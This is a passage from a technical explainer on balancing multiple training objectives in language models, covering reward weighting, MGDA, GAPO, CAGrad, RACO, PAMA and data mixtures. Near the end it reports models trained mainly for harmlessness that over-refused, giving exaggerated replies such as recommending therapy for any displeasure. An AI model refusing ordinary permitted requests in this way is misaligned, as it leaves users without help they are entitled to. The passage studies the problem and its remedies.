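The approach looks riskier for safety. If a reward is 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of responses earn it, its coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 1 when half the responses are safe and 0.1 when 99% are. At 99%, harmlessness would therefore get a tenth of the weight of a reward that half the responses earn, even though the rare remaining failures are real mistakes rather than noise. With GRPO, harmlessness loses even more influence, because the weight multiplies a raw reward whose spread has also shrunk.

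The coefficient also depends on where the reward scale starts, since adding a constant to a reward changes its mean. He and colleagues therefore subtract the lowest possible score first. Most reward models have no lowest possible score, so the researchers suggest using the lowest score in the batch instead, but then a single bad response can change the balance.

### Dynamic reward weighting

Lu, Wang and colleagues published two methods for language models in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (September 2025). They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with three rewards of 0 or 1, given for a correct answer, for a response shorter than the model's recent average, and for clarity, which a program judged by looking for words such as "first" and "second". They compared their methods with three sets of fixed weights and with PAMA, a method that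 combines gradients.

In the hypervolume-guided method, the developer chooses the weights and they stay fixed. After each step, the algorithm tests the model and measures how much it extends the Pareto front of the models so far. The hypervolume is the volume of the region of scores that those models match or beat, and $\Delta HV$ is how much the new model adds to it. The algorithm then multiplies the total reward of every response in the next step by

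$$0.5 + 1.5 \tanh(\Delta HV).$$

This strengthens updates after the model has made progress, but it doesn't change the balance between the rewards. It should have no effect under GRPO, which cancels any factor common to all the rewards. Yet with the weights that favored accuracy, accuracy under GRPO rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and average length fell from 701 to 619 tokens. Unless the code differs from the published algorithm, those differences are a rough measure of how much results vary between runs.

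The gradient-based method does change the balance. It starts with equal weights and measures how well each objective's gradient agrees with the sum of all the gradients:

$$I_i = \nabla J_i \cdot \sum_k \nabla J_k, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i\, e^{\eta I_i/\mu},$$

where $J_i$ is the expected reward for objective $i$, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ controls how slowly the weights move. The algorithm then rescales the weights to sum to one. An objective gains weight if its gradient is long or if improving it helps the others. In the experiment, the weight on short responses soon fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

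Under GRPO, this model matched the accuracy of the best fixed weights in the same experiment and gave much shorter answers. But Lu and colleagues changed the learning-rate schedule and turned off clipping for this experiment. Its fixed-weight baselines also did worse than the same weights in the hypervolume experiment. The table compares the two experiments' results for the fixed weights that put the least emphasis on accuracy. Each figure is an average over the Pareto front from that training run.

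| Algorithm | Weights | Experiment | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | fixed | gradient-based | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| | moving | gradient-based | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |
| | fixed | hypervolume | 83.7% | 650 | 0.970 |
| REINFORCE | fixed | gradient-based | 75.5% | 1,361 | 0.825 |
| | moving | gradient-based | 80.2% | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| | fixed | hypervolume | 77.8% | 676 | 0.985 |
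| RLOO | fixed | gradient-based | 83.0% | 824 | 0.940 |
| | moving | gradient-based | 82.0% | 701 | 0.980 |
| | fixed | hypervolume | 83.0% | 565 | 0.967 |

REINFORCE and RLOO are simpler relatives of PPO that, like GRPO, work without a value model. Under GRPO, fixed weights with the other settings did about as well as moving weights. Under REINFORCE, fixed weights gave somewhat lower accuracy, but the answers were little more than half as long. However, for REINFORCE in the hypervolume experiment, the researchers reported the fastest-converging of three runs. PAMA reached only 34% to 38% accuracy, but the researchers had to write their own version of it because the code was not public.

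The researchers also tested both methods on other mathematics problems, on database code that had to be correct and secure, and on models from three other families. They report better trade-offs than with fixed weights. A typical gradient-based run took 24 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 14 hours for the hypervolume method.

For helpfulness and harmlessness, the gradient-based rule could make dominance worse. In the 120-degree example, $I_i$ is 95 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness. If $\eta/\mu$ is 0.01, a single update multiplies the ratio of the helpfulness weight to the harmlessness weight by 2.7, even though harmlessness was already getting worse. The rule is designed to raise the sum of the objectives, and the larger objective contributes most to that sum. Lu and colleagues also report limited gains for two models whose accuracy fell whenever their answers got shorter, so the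 method helps least when the objectives conflict.

### Sums of unlike losses

Some training runs add losses that measure entirely different things. InstructGPT is the best-known early example. Reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard language tasks, so its developers added a pretraining term:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

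They set $\gamma$ to 27.8. The right value depends on the units of the reward and on how the code averages each term over tokens and examples, so 27.8 doesn't mean that pretraining mattered 28 times as much as the reward.

Weighting by one over the loss can't set the coefficient on a PPO or GRPO policy loss. At the start of an update, this loss is minus the average advantage, which is zero after standardization. The gradient can still be large, because the loss pushes up the probabilities of responses with positive advantages and pushes down those of responses with negative advantages. One over the loss is undefined at zero, and a loss close to zero would give a huge weight, which would be negative if the loss were negative.

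Developers often add an imitation loss to DPO, $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which trains the model to reproduce the chosen response. DPO's own loss depends only on how the chosen response's probability changes relative to the rejected response's, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fell, on training and test data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) reports that a significant portion of the chosen responses became much less likely after one pass through the data.

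The developer has to choose $\alpha$, the weight on the imitation loss, but the balance between imitation and DPO shifts during training even if $\alpha$ is fixed. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, $\alpha$ is 0.03, and the imitation loss sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens. At the start, DPO pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response with a strength of 0.05 and imitation with a strength of 0.03. Once the DPO loss for the pair has fallen to 0.05, DPO's push is only 0.005, a sixth of imitation's. If the code instead averages the imitation loss over a 200-token response, imitation's push is 0.00015 throughout. A published coefficient is therefore hard to reuse without knowing whether the original code summed or averaged the loss.

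Developers also combine imitation with reinforcement learning, although *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they usually run the two in sequence. When they run them together, current methods tend to set the loss weights according to the model's performance. The method in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) samples several answers to each question and sets both weights from the share that are correct. This makes sense because when every answer is wrong, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from, but the model can still learn by imitating a worked solution.

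The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes several other rules. Some adjust the coefficients according to the model's uncertainty or the diversity of its answers, and AMFT learns the balance with a separate controller. CHORD, from *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025), gradually shifts from imitation to reinforcement learning on a preset schedule. BRIDGE separates the two by letting imitation change only small modules added to the model.

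## Combining the gradients instead of the losses

GradNorm compares the lengths of the gradients but doesn't account for whether they conflict. An algorithm that keeps the gradients separate can also use their directions to look for an update that improves every objective. Such updates exist for the gradients of length 10 and 1 at 120 degrees, although the plain sum isn't one of them. The standard way to find such an update is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) made MGDA practical for deep networks.

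### The shortest average of the gradients

MGDA takes a weighted average of the gradients $g_1, \dots, g_m$, using weights that are never negative and sum to one. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the gradients. For two gradients drawn as arrows from the same point, it is the straight line between their tips. MGDA picks the shortest vector in this set:

$$d = \sum_i \alpha_i g_i, \qquad \text{where } \alpha \text{ minimizes } \Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i g_i\Big\|^2.$$

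It isn't obvious that the shortest average should help every objective, but the proof takes only a few lines. Start at $d$ and move a small fraction $t$ of the way towards one of the gradients, $g_i$. The new point is still in the hull, so it can't be shorter than $d$:

$$\|d + t(g_i - d)\|^2 = \|d\|^2 + 2t\, d \cdot (g_i - d) + t^2 \|g_i - d\|^2 \ \ge\ \|d\|^2.$$

For a small enough $t$ the last term is negligible, so $d \cdot (g_i - d)$ can't be negative. This means that

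$$g_i \cdot d \ \ge\ \|d\|^2.$$

A small step $-\eta d$ thus lowers every loss by at least $\eta \|d\|^2$. If $\alpha_i$ is strictly between 0 and 1, $d$ can also move slightly away from $g_i$ without leaving the hull, so the inequality becomes an equality. All the objectives with such weights therefore improve by the same amount, as Li and colleagues prove in their GAPO paper.

If the shortest average is zero, the gradients cancel and no direction improves all the objectives. Researchers call a model at this point Pareto stationary. Every Pareto optimal model is Pareto stationary, but Sener and Koltun point out that a Pareto stationary model may not be Pareto optimal.

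MGDA also handles overlapping objectives, because repeating a gradient doesn't change the convex hull and so doesn't change the update. In the earlier case of four identical gradients against one for harmlessness, all of length 1, MGDA gives harmlessness half the weight and splits the other half among the other four. When the two directions are 120 degrees apart, this update improves all five objectives, whereas adding the five gradients makes harmlessness worse.

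### The smallest gradient takes over

For two gradients, Sener and Koltun give the weight on the first as

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{(g_2 - g_1) \cdot g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Take $g_1 = (10,\ 0)$ and $g_2 = (0,\ 1)$. The difference $g_2 - g_1$ is $(-10,\ 1)$, its inner product with $g_2$ is 1, and its squared length is 101. The weights are therefore $1/101 = 0.0099$ and $0.9901$, and the update is

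$$d = 0.0099 \times (10,\ 0) + 0.9901 \times (0,\ 1) = (0.099,\ 0.990).$$

This MGDA vector is within 6 degrees of the smaller gradient, and each loss falls by $0.99\eta$. The plain sum, $(10,\ 1)$, points mostly along the larger gradient and would lower the first loss by $100\eta$ but the second by only $\eta$.

What counts as equal progress depends on the units of the losses. If a developer multiplies the first loss by ten, MGDA still lowers both losses by about the same amount, but that amount is now a tenth as much progress on the first objective in its original units. MGDA can even put all the weight on the smaller gradient. When the gradients are $(10,\ 0)$ and $(0.5,\ 0.866)$, which are 60 degrees apart, the shortest weighted average is the second gradient.

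A gradient may be small because the model has almost met that objective. MGDA then directs most of the update toward it, while an objective with a lot of room to improve progresses slowly.

### GAPO

Li and colleagues' remedy in GAPO is to rescale the gradients before looking for the shortest average. They replace each $g_i$ with

$$\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^p},$$

where $p$ is 1 or 2. With $p = 1$, every gradient has length 1. With $p = 2$, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to 0.1, so the longest becomes the shortest and MGDA's bias towards short vectors now favors it. The combined direction still improves every objective. For small steps, objectives with weights between 0 and 1 improve at relative rates of

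$$\frac{\text{improvement in objective } i}{\text{improvement in objective } j} = \frac{\|g_i\|^p}{\|g_j\|^p}.$$

Plain MGDA corresponds to $p = 0$. The table shows how much each loss falls, as a multiple of $\eta$, when the gradients have lengths 10 and 1 and every method takes a step of the same length.

| Method | Long gradient, 90 degrees apart | Short gradient, 90 degrees apart | Long gradient, 120 degrees apart | Short gradient, 120 degrees apart |
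|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 9.95 | 0.10 | 9.96 | −0.42 (rises) |
| MGDA | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.07 | 0.71 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 9.95 | 0.10 | 8.22 | 0.08 |

When two gradients are at a right angle, GAPO with $p=2$ takes the same step as their plain sum. When they conflict, its step points in the same direction as that of PCGrad, the method from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, which removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other and then adds the results. Setting $p$ above zero makes objectives with longer gradients improve faster. This assumes that those objectives have more left to learn, which Wu and colleagues' results cast doubt on.

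With two objectives and $p=1$, GAPO just adds the two unit-length gradients with equal weights, because the midpoint between two vectors of length 1 is always their shortest weighted average, whatever the angle between them. At $p=1$, the MGDA search for the shortest average can change the weights only when there are three or more objectives, but the experiments used two.

### GAPO's scores

In the experiment with Mistral-7B described earlier, Li and colleagues used PPO with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, MGDA scored 7.34 for helpfulness and 5.94 for harmlessness, lower on both than GAPO with either setting. The table gives results on Anthropic's test prompts, which the researchers didn't use for training. Fast RL adjusts the weights on the rewards during training.

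| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, after SFT | 5.75 | 5.25 | 75.2% |
| PPO on helpfulness alone | 9.44 | −5.02 | 51.3% |
| PPO on harmlessness alone | −2.53 | 13.07 | 99.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 7.62 | 5.70 | 75.8% |
| Fast RL | 12.37 | 8.54 | 86.8% |
| MGDA | 10.90 | 8.22 | 84.0% |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 12.56 | 9.82 | 89.5% |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 12.87 | 9.58 | 88.9% |

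GAPO beat MGDA on both objectives, as we would expect if MGDA had been holding back the objective with the longer gradient. But Fast RL, which never separates the gradients, also beat MGDA and came close to GAPO on helpfulness.

The comparison with Safe RLHF is less informative. Li and colleagues set its limit on the average cost at zero. The starting model was already below that limit, so the multiplier fell quickly and training did little to improve harmlessness. A stricter limit would have made a better test.

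Li and colleagues trained against the same reward and cost models that produced these scores, so a model that had learned to exploit their errors would also score well. They therefore had GPT-4o compare each model with the starting model, on 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 provocative ones for harmlessness. GAPO with $p=1$ did better than Safe RLHF and was competitive with both single-objective models. It also clearly beat GAPO with $p=2$, although the reward and cost models had scored the two about equally.

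A discrepancy in the paper makes it hard to say what caused the gains. In the main text, the weights multiply the rescaled gradients, but in the appendix's update rule they multiply the original losses. With two objectives and $p=1$, both weights are one half, so the appendix's rule is an equal-weight sum of the two PPO losses. If the code followed the appendix, the best-performing version of GAPO didn't rebalance anything. An equal-weight sum would have been a useful baseline, but the paper doesn't report one.

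Another version, P-GAPO, lets developers give the objectives unequal importance by adding the unit-length gradients with chosen weights. The researchers compared it with fixed weights on the rewards, giving helpfulness a weight of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. P-GAPO did better in most cases at 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8.

### MGDA-Decoupled

Dividing a gradient by its length removes any sign of whether its objective is nearly finished. In MGDA-Decoupled (April 2026), Vári-Kakas and colleagues divide by the loss instead. They find the weights that make

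$$\Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i \frac{g_i}{L_i}\Big\|$$

as small as possible and then apply them to the original gradients, so that the update is $\sum_i \alpha_i g_i$.

An objective gets more weight if its loss is large compared with its gradient. The researchers interpret the ratio $L_i/\|g_i\|$ as a rough estimate of how far the model is from the objective's optimum. For the bowl-shaped loss $\frac{1}{2}hz^2$, the gradient is $hz$, so the ratio is $z/2$, half the distance to the minimum. The curvature $h$ cancels, so steepness alone doesn't make an objective look further from its optimum.

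Their demonstration is the two-parameter problem from the earlier discussion of loss levels, with losses

$$L_1 = \theta_1^2 + (\theta_2 - 1)^2, \qquad L_2 = 20\big(e^{(\|\theta\|^2 - 1)^2} - 1\big).$$

The first loss is a simple bowl with its minimum at $(0,\ 1)$. The second is a steep valley that runs along the circle of radius 1 and passes through the same point. At the start, the two gradients are 138 degrees apart. Every method used Adam, and the measure was the number of steps it took to get within 0.01 of the shared optimum.

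| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | 265 |
| MGDA with unit-length gradients | 319 |
| GroupDRO | 823 |
| Equal weights | 1,201 |
| MGDA | stalled |

MGDA stalled when it reached the circle, where the second loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. MGDA gives that objective almost all the weight there, so the combined update shrinks to nearly zero. MGDA-Decoupled avoids this early on by giving the bowl more weight, about 0.91 at the starting point.

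The problem suits the method because both losses can reach zero, which preference losses usually can't. In the earlier example of judges who split 60 to 40 on honesty, the loss can't fall below 0.67. When the model reaches that level, the honesty gradient is zero but the loss is still high, so the ratio becomes infinite, as if the objective were still far from its optimum. MGDA-Decoupled would then give honesty almost all the weight and stall, as MGDA did on the circle. In practice, noise from the small batches would keep the gradient above zero, but much of the update would be that noise.

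Applying the weights to the original gradients also removes MGDA's guarantee. Suppose two gradients of length 1 are 120 degrees apart and the losses are 0.6 and 0.3. The plain sum of the gradients improves both objectives, but MGDA-Decoupled gives the gradients weights of 0.71 and 0.29, which raises the second loss by $0.07\eta$. When the losses are equal, as at the start of DPO training, the weights are the same as plain MGDA's, so the method initially has the same bias towards the smallest gradient.

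### Small gains on UltraFeedback

Vári-Kakas and colleagues then trained two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-0.5B, on UltraFeedback. This dataset has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, scored from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. For each objective, they used DPO to train on the pairs of responses with different scores. GPT-4o compared the resulting models' answers with the best-scoring response in the dataset, and the researchers measured success by the share of wins minus the share of losses.

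On overall quality, MGDA-Decoupled raised this figure by 2.3 percentage points for Gemma, the only statistically significant gain among the methods tested. For Qwen, all the methods gave significant gains, including 4.7 points for MGDA-Decoupled and 4.1 for MGDA with unit-length gradients.

MGDA-Decoupled also beat equal weights on each of the four objectives with both models, but only by 0.3 to 0.7 points for Gemma and 0.3 to 1.4 for Qwen. The dataset had little conflict between objectives to resolve, because it has no harmlessness objective and honesty and truthfulness often agree. The researchers suspect that the strong penalty on drifting from the reference model ($\beta = 0.5$) also made the gradients more similar. They expect larger gains when the objectives oppose each other, but they didn't test this.

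### CAGrad

MGDA and MGDA-Decoupled have no setting for how much each objective matters. Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), from 2021, starts from the average gradient and corrects it by a limited amount. Chen and colleagues replace the average with a weighted sum, $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$, where $w_i$ is the importance the user gives to objective $i$. CAGrad then looks for the update $G$ that does the most for the objective that benefits least:

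$$\max_G \ \min_i \ g_i \cdot G \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|G - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|.$$

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the update may move from the weighted sum. With $c = 0$ there is no correction. The solution has the form

$$G = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\, \frac{G_p}{\|G_p\|}, \qquad G_p = \sum_i p_i g_i,$$

where the correction weights $p$ sum to one and minimize $G_p \cdot g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$.

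For the gradients of length 10 and 1 at 120 degrees, with equal weights, the averaged gradient has length 4.77 and would raise the harmlessness loss by $2\eta$. CAGrad's correction uses only the harmlessness gradient, so $p = (0,\ 1)$. With $c = 0.4$ the correction has length 1.91, and the harmlessness loss still rises by $0.09\eta$. It falls only when $c$ is above 0.42. CAGrad therefore limits the increase in the weaker objective's loss, but doesn't guarantee that this loss falls at every step.

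### Clipping the correction in RACO

Chen and colleagues found that CAGrad could overcorrect in language models. When a user gave one objective 80% of the weight, the correction often favored the other objective. Their method, RACO (Reward-free Alignment for Conflicted Objectives), therefore caps each correction weight at the weight the user chose.

1. Compute the DPO loss and its gradient $g_i$ for each objective on a small batch of preference pairs.
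2. Form the weighted sum $g_0$.
3. Find the correction weights $p$, as in CAGrad.
4. Replace each $p_i$ with the smaller of $p_i$ and $w_i$.
5. Add up the gradients with these clipped weights, rescale the result to length $c\,\|g_0\|$, and add it to $g_0$.
6. Move the parameters a small step against the total.

Because the fifth step rescales the correction, clipping can change its direction but not its length. If the correction goes entirely to one objective, clipping has no effect. In the example above, if the user gives harmlessness only 5% of the weight, its weighted gradient has length 0.05. But with $c = 0.4$, the correction along that gradient has length 3.79, with or without clipping. RACO therefore follows the user's weights only loosely.

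The paper proves that RACO converges if the learning rate is small enough. Since $c$ is below 1, the correction is always shorter than $g_0$ and can't reverse it, so the weighted loss keeps falling. Any point where training settles is therefore stationary for the weighted loss, and so Pareto stationary. But plain gradient descent on the weighted loss settles at such points too, so the theorem is no reason to expect a better final model from RACO.

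A second theorem states that with two objectives, clipping never reduces the guaranteed fall in the weighted loss from a single step, and usually increases it, because clipping turns the correction towards $g_0$. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts on which the objectives, weighted 5% and 95%, disagree completely. After one step, the weighted loss is 0.39 with clipping, 0.44 without it and 0.42 with the plain weighted sum. The table shows the losses after 100 steps.

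| Method | Loss with 5% weight | Loss with 95% weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Plain weighted sum | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| CAGrad with clipping | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The plain weighted sum reached the lowest final weighted loss, CAGrad protected the minor objective best, and clipping fell between the two. Clipping is more a way to choose how much to protect a low-priority objective than a way to speed up training.

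### RACO on summaries and safety

In the first experiments, Chen and colleagues trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts well and briefly. In 60% of the roughly 93,000 preference pairs, the better summary was also the longer one, so the two objectives conflicted. When one objective had 80% of the weight and the other 20%, training on the weighted sum of DPO losses generally improved the more heavily weighted objective and worsened the other, while RACO improved both. Clipping helped most at these uneven weights and less at equal weights.

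The safety experiments used BeaverTails, a set of preference pairs labeled separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They covered Qwen and Gemma models of about 4 billion parameters, in base and instruction-tuned versions. They compared RACO with the weighted sum and with AMoPO, which adapts the weights on the objectives during training. Separate grading models scored the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and RACO generally gave better combinations of the two. When harmlessness had most of the weight, RACO was slightly less harmless than the other methods but much more helpful.

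GPT-5.1 also judged pairs of answers, with instructions to put harmlessness first. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the comparisons against each method on each model. Its win rate ranged from 47% to 71% at equal weights and fell as low as 43% with 80% of the weight on harmlessness. In each of these two settings, it was below 50% in three of the eight cases. The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, with ties counted as half a win. If so, the sampling error is more than 5 points, and many of these results are too close to 50% to show which method is better.

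The clearest difference is that RACO's models stayed safer when helpfulness had most of the weight. In one example, a user announced a plan to break someone's bicycle brakes. The AMoPO model called it a great plan, and the model trained on the weighted sum suggested talking to an adult. RACO's model told the user not to do it and pointed out that it was illegal. The researchers chose this example themselves and tuned $c$ for each kind of model, from 0.4 to 0.8.

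### PAMA

All these methods need a separate gradient for every objective. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, avoid this with PAMA, the method that did so poorly in Lu and colleagues' own implementation. In policy-gradient training, each objective's gradient for a token is that objective's advantage multiplied by a vector that depends only on the model. For a single token, the gradients of all the objectives therefore lie along one line, and MGDA's search for the shortest average becomes a problem about ordinary numbers:

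$$\min_\alpha \Big(\sum_i \alpha_i A_i\Big)^2.$$

If some advantages are positive and others negative, the best value of the average is zero. If all are positive, it is the smallest of them. PAMA also replaces every negative advantage with zero, which He and Maghsudi say makes training more stable. The combined advantage is then simply

$$A = \min_i \, \max(A_i,\ 0).$$

Training reinforces a choice only if it scores above the baseline on every objective, and the smallest of its advantages determines how strongly. Of the four responses scored for helpfulness and harmlessness in the discussion of GRPO, only response B is above average on both. If we use standardized scores as the advantages, B gets an advantage of 0.63 and the other three get zero, so training doesn't push the model away from the harmful responses. If no response is above average on every objective, the model learns nothing,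 which is a serious risk when the objectives conflict. Rewarding the smaller of correctness and brevity had a similar weakness.

He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point. The proof leaves out the average over tokens and treats each objective's advantage as a single number. A real batch contains many tokens with different advantages, and the weights that balance the objectives for one token may not balance them for another. The guarantee therefore probably does not cover actual training.

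PAMA beat a fixed weighted sum and an approximate form of MGDA at training GPT-2 (125 million parameters) to write long, positive film reviews. It scored 2.32 on sentiment, compared with 1.62 for the fixed sum and 1.47 for MGDA, and also had the highest length score. With LLaMA-2 (7 billion parameters), the two rewards were for harmlessness and length.

| Method | Harmlessness | Length |
|---|---|---|
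| Approximate MGDA | −0.28 | 9.08 |
| Fixed weighted sum | −0.13 | 5.35 |
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 |

PAMA had the best harmlessness score but the worst length score in the LLaMA-2 experiment, which used only one random seed. He and Maghsudi nevertheless describe it as consistently better.

### The cost of separate gradients

Sener and Koltun note that MGDA needs one backward pass, the computation that produces a gradient, for each objective. Since backward passes usually take longer than forward ones, this roughly multiplies training time by the number of objectives. Their shortcut needs only one backward pass, but it requires each task to have its own output layers, which helpfulness and harmlessness don't have in a language model. In reinforcement learning the slowdown is smaller, because the model generates and scores its responses only once.

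Memory is often the tighter limit. At two bytes per parameter, a gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, so five objectives need 70 gigabytes for their gradients alone. GAPO avoids this by using only the last layer's gradients, so its guarantee covers only that layer. If the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients agree there but conflict in earlier layers, GAPO can't detect the conflict.

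Finding the weights takes much less time than the backward passes. He and Maghsudi estimate that comparing ten gradients with $10^{10}$ entries each takes about $10^{12}$ operations, compared with ten for PAMA. But one backward pass through a model of that size, on 2,500 tokens, takes about $10^{14}$ operations. Vári-Kakas and colleagues found that comparing their four gradients added negligible overhead. PAMA saves time mainly by combining the objectives before the backward pass, so it needs only one.

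### Noisy gradients and Adam

Each gradient is estimated from a small batch, and noise in the estimates affects the weights. For two gradients at a right angle, MGDA's weights are inversely proportional to their squared lengths. Suppose both true gradients have length 1, but one estimate also contains noise of length 3, at a right angle to both. Its squared length is then 10, so it gets a weight of 1/11, although the true gradients are equally long. Dividing each gradient by its measured length, as GAPO does, reduces this distortion but still underweights the noisy objective.

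The guarantees also assume exact gradients. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover small batches and that a full analysis would have to account for how sensitive clipping is to noise. A direction that improves every objective on one batch can make some of them worse on the rest of the data.

Adam can undo the balance even without noise. For the gradients of length 10 and 1 at 120 degrees, MGDA's update is $(0.07,\ 0.82)$, which lowers both losses equally. If the gradients stay constant, Adam takes the same step as it would for the plain sum, $-\eta(1,\ 1)$, which lowers the helpfulness loss by far more than the harmlessness loss. Rotating both gradients by 45 degrees changes Adam's step to $-\eta(-1,\ 1)$, which doesn't improve helpfulness at all. The model therefore doesn't move in the direction that MGDA finds, and the proofs don't account for this.

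### Stopping at a poor compromise

Even when MGDA reaches a Pareto-stationary point, the result may be bad. Suppose the only training prompt is the request for the senator's address, and the model can either supply it or decline. The gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness then point in exactly opposite directions, so their shortest average is zero however often the model supplies the address. MGDA therefore doesn't change the model, and neither does GAPO with either setting, whereas a plain sum of the rewards would teach the model to decline.

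With many prompts, training can usually improve both objectives somewhat, but where it stops still depends on where it starts. The model that Li and colleagues trained on harmlessness alone refused most prompts. If no change could make that model more helpful without making it at all more harmful, MGDA would leave it unchanged, even if a tiny loss of harmlessness would make it far more helpful.

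## Setting the balance through the data or by merging models

A developer can also set the balance by choosing how many examples of each kind the model is trained on, which doesn't require computing separate gradients or changing the training algorithm.

### A data mixture is a set of weights

Suppose a developer draws each training example from the dataset for objective $k$ with probability $w_k$. Write $\ell$ for the loss on one example and $L_k$ for the average loss on that dataset. The expected loss is then

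$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] = \sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{E}_k[\ell] = \sum_k w_k L_k,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_k$ is the average over dataset $k$. The same holds for the gradient. A mixture with 20% harmlessness data and 80% helpfulness data therefore has the same target as a weighted sum of the two losses with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and some translation experiments set their weights this way.

Mixing data therefore has the same weakness as adding losses. Wu and colleagues sampled their tasks equally often, and one task's gradients were still up to 5.7 times as long as another's. Pooling datasets without choosing proportions also sets weights, because the largest dataset gets the most weight. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, so pooling them gives helpfulness 73% of the weight.

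Sampling an objective less often is equivalent to lowering its loss weight only on average. If 1% of the examples concern harmlessness and each batch has 32 examples, only about 27.5% of batches contain one. Adam and gradient clipping act on every batch separately, so an objective that appears in only some batches can affect the model differently from one that appears in every batch with a small weight.

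### Counting tokens instead of examples

When a model learns to write responses, the balance also depends on how the code averages the loss. Suppose 10% of the examples are refusals of 30 tokens and 90% are answers of 400 tokens. In 100 examples there are 300 refusal tokens and 36,000 answer tokens. If the code averages over all tokens, refusals get 0.8% of the weight. If it averages within each example first, they get 10%. In general, with $n_k$ for the average length of a response in dataset $k$, the share under token averaging is

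$$\frac{w_k n_k}{\sum_j w_j n_j}.$$

Under token averaging, refusals would have to make up 60% of the examples to get 10% of the weight. Averaging within each example avoids this, but then each refusal token counts 13 times as much as an answer token.

Some code averages the loss over the tokens in each small batch and then averages the batches. With two examples per batch, refusals get 2.3% of the weight on average. A batch of two refusals is rare, but it counts as much as a batch of two long answers. With this method, the balance depends on the batch size, which developers often choose to fit their hardware's memory.

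### How Anthropic mixed its data

Reward models have one loss per pair of responses, so token counts don't affect the weights. In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures that ranged from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons, so the total amount of data couldn't explain differences between their results.

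Accuracy averaged over the two objectives peaked distinctly at a particular mixture for small models, but for large models it was nearly flat across the middle of the range and fell steeply only near the extremes. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models may in effect learn to classify a request first and then score the response by the standard for that kind of request. A model that does this well needs less careful mixing, because training on examples of one kind hardly affects how it scores the other.

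Weighting the losses gave the same pattern. Raising the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10 reduced helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest.

Reinforcement learning caused more trouble. Early in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Responses to harmlessness prompts scored near the top of the range found in the comparison data, while helpfulness scores were ordinary. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. Refusing is easy to learn because the model only has to recognize a harmful request. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

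The rest of the problem came from how Bai and colleagues collected the harmlessness data. Workers picked the more harmful response and the conversation continued from there, so the data after the first turn contained examples of what to avoid but no skilled replies, such as explaining why a request is harmful and trying to talk the user out of it. Changing the proportions couldn't have supplied those replies. Bai and colleagues recommended asking workers to choose the best response instead.

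### What mixed data cost small reward models

The June 2026 study by Tanwar and Atanasova also measured how far the reward models trained on both kinds of data fell behind those trained on one. The researchers trained 54 reward models from six small language models, using three random seeds for each kind of training. The table shows their accuracy on new comparisons of the kind they had trained on.

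| Base model | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
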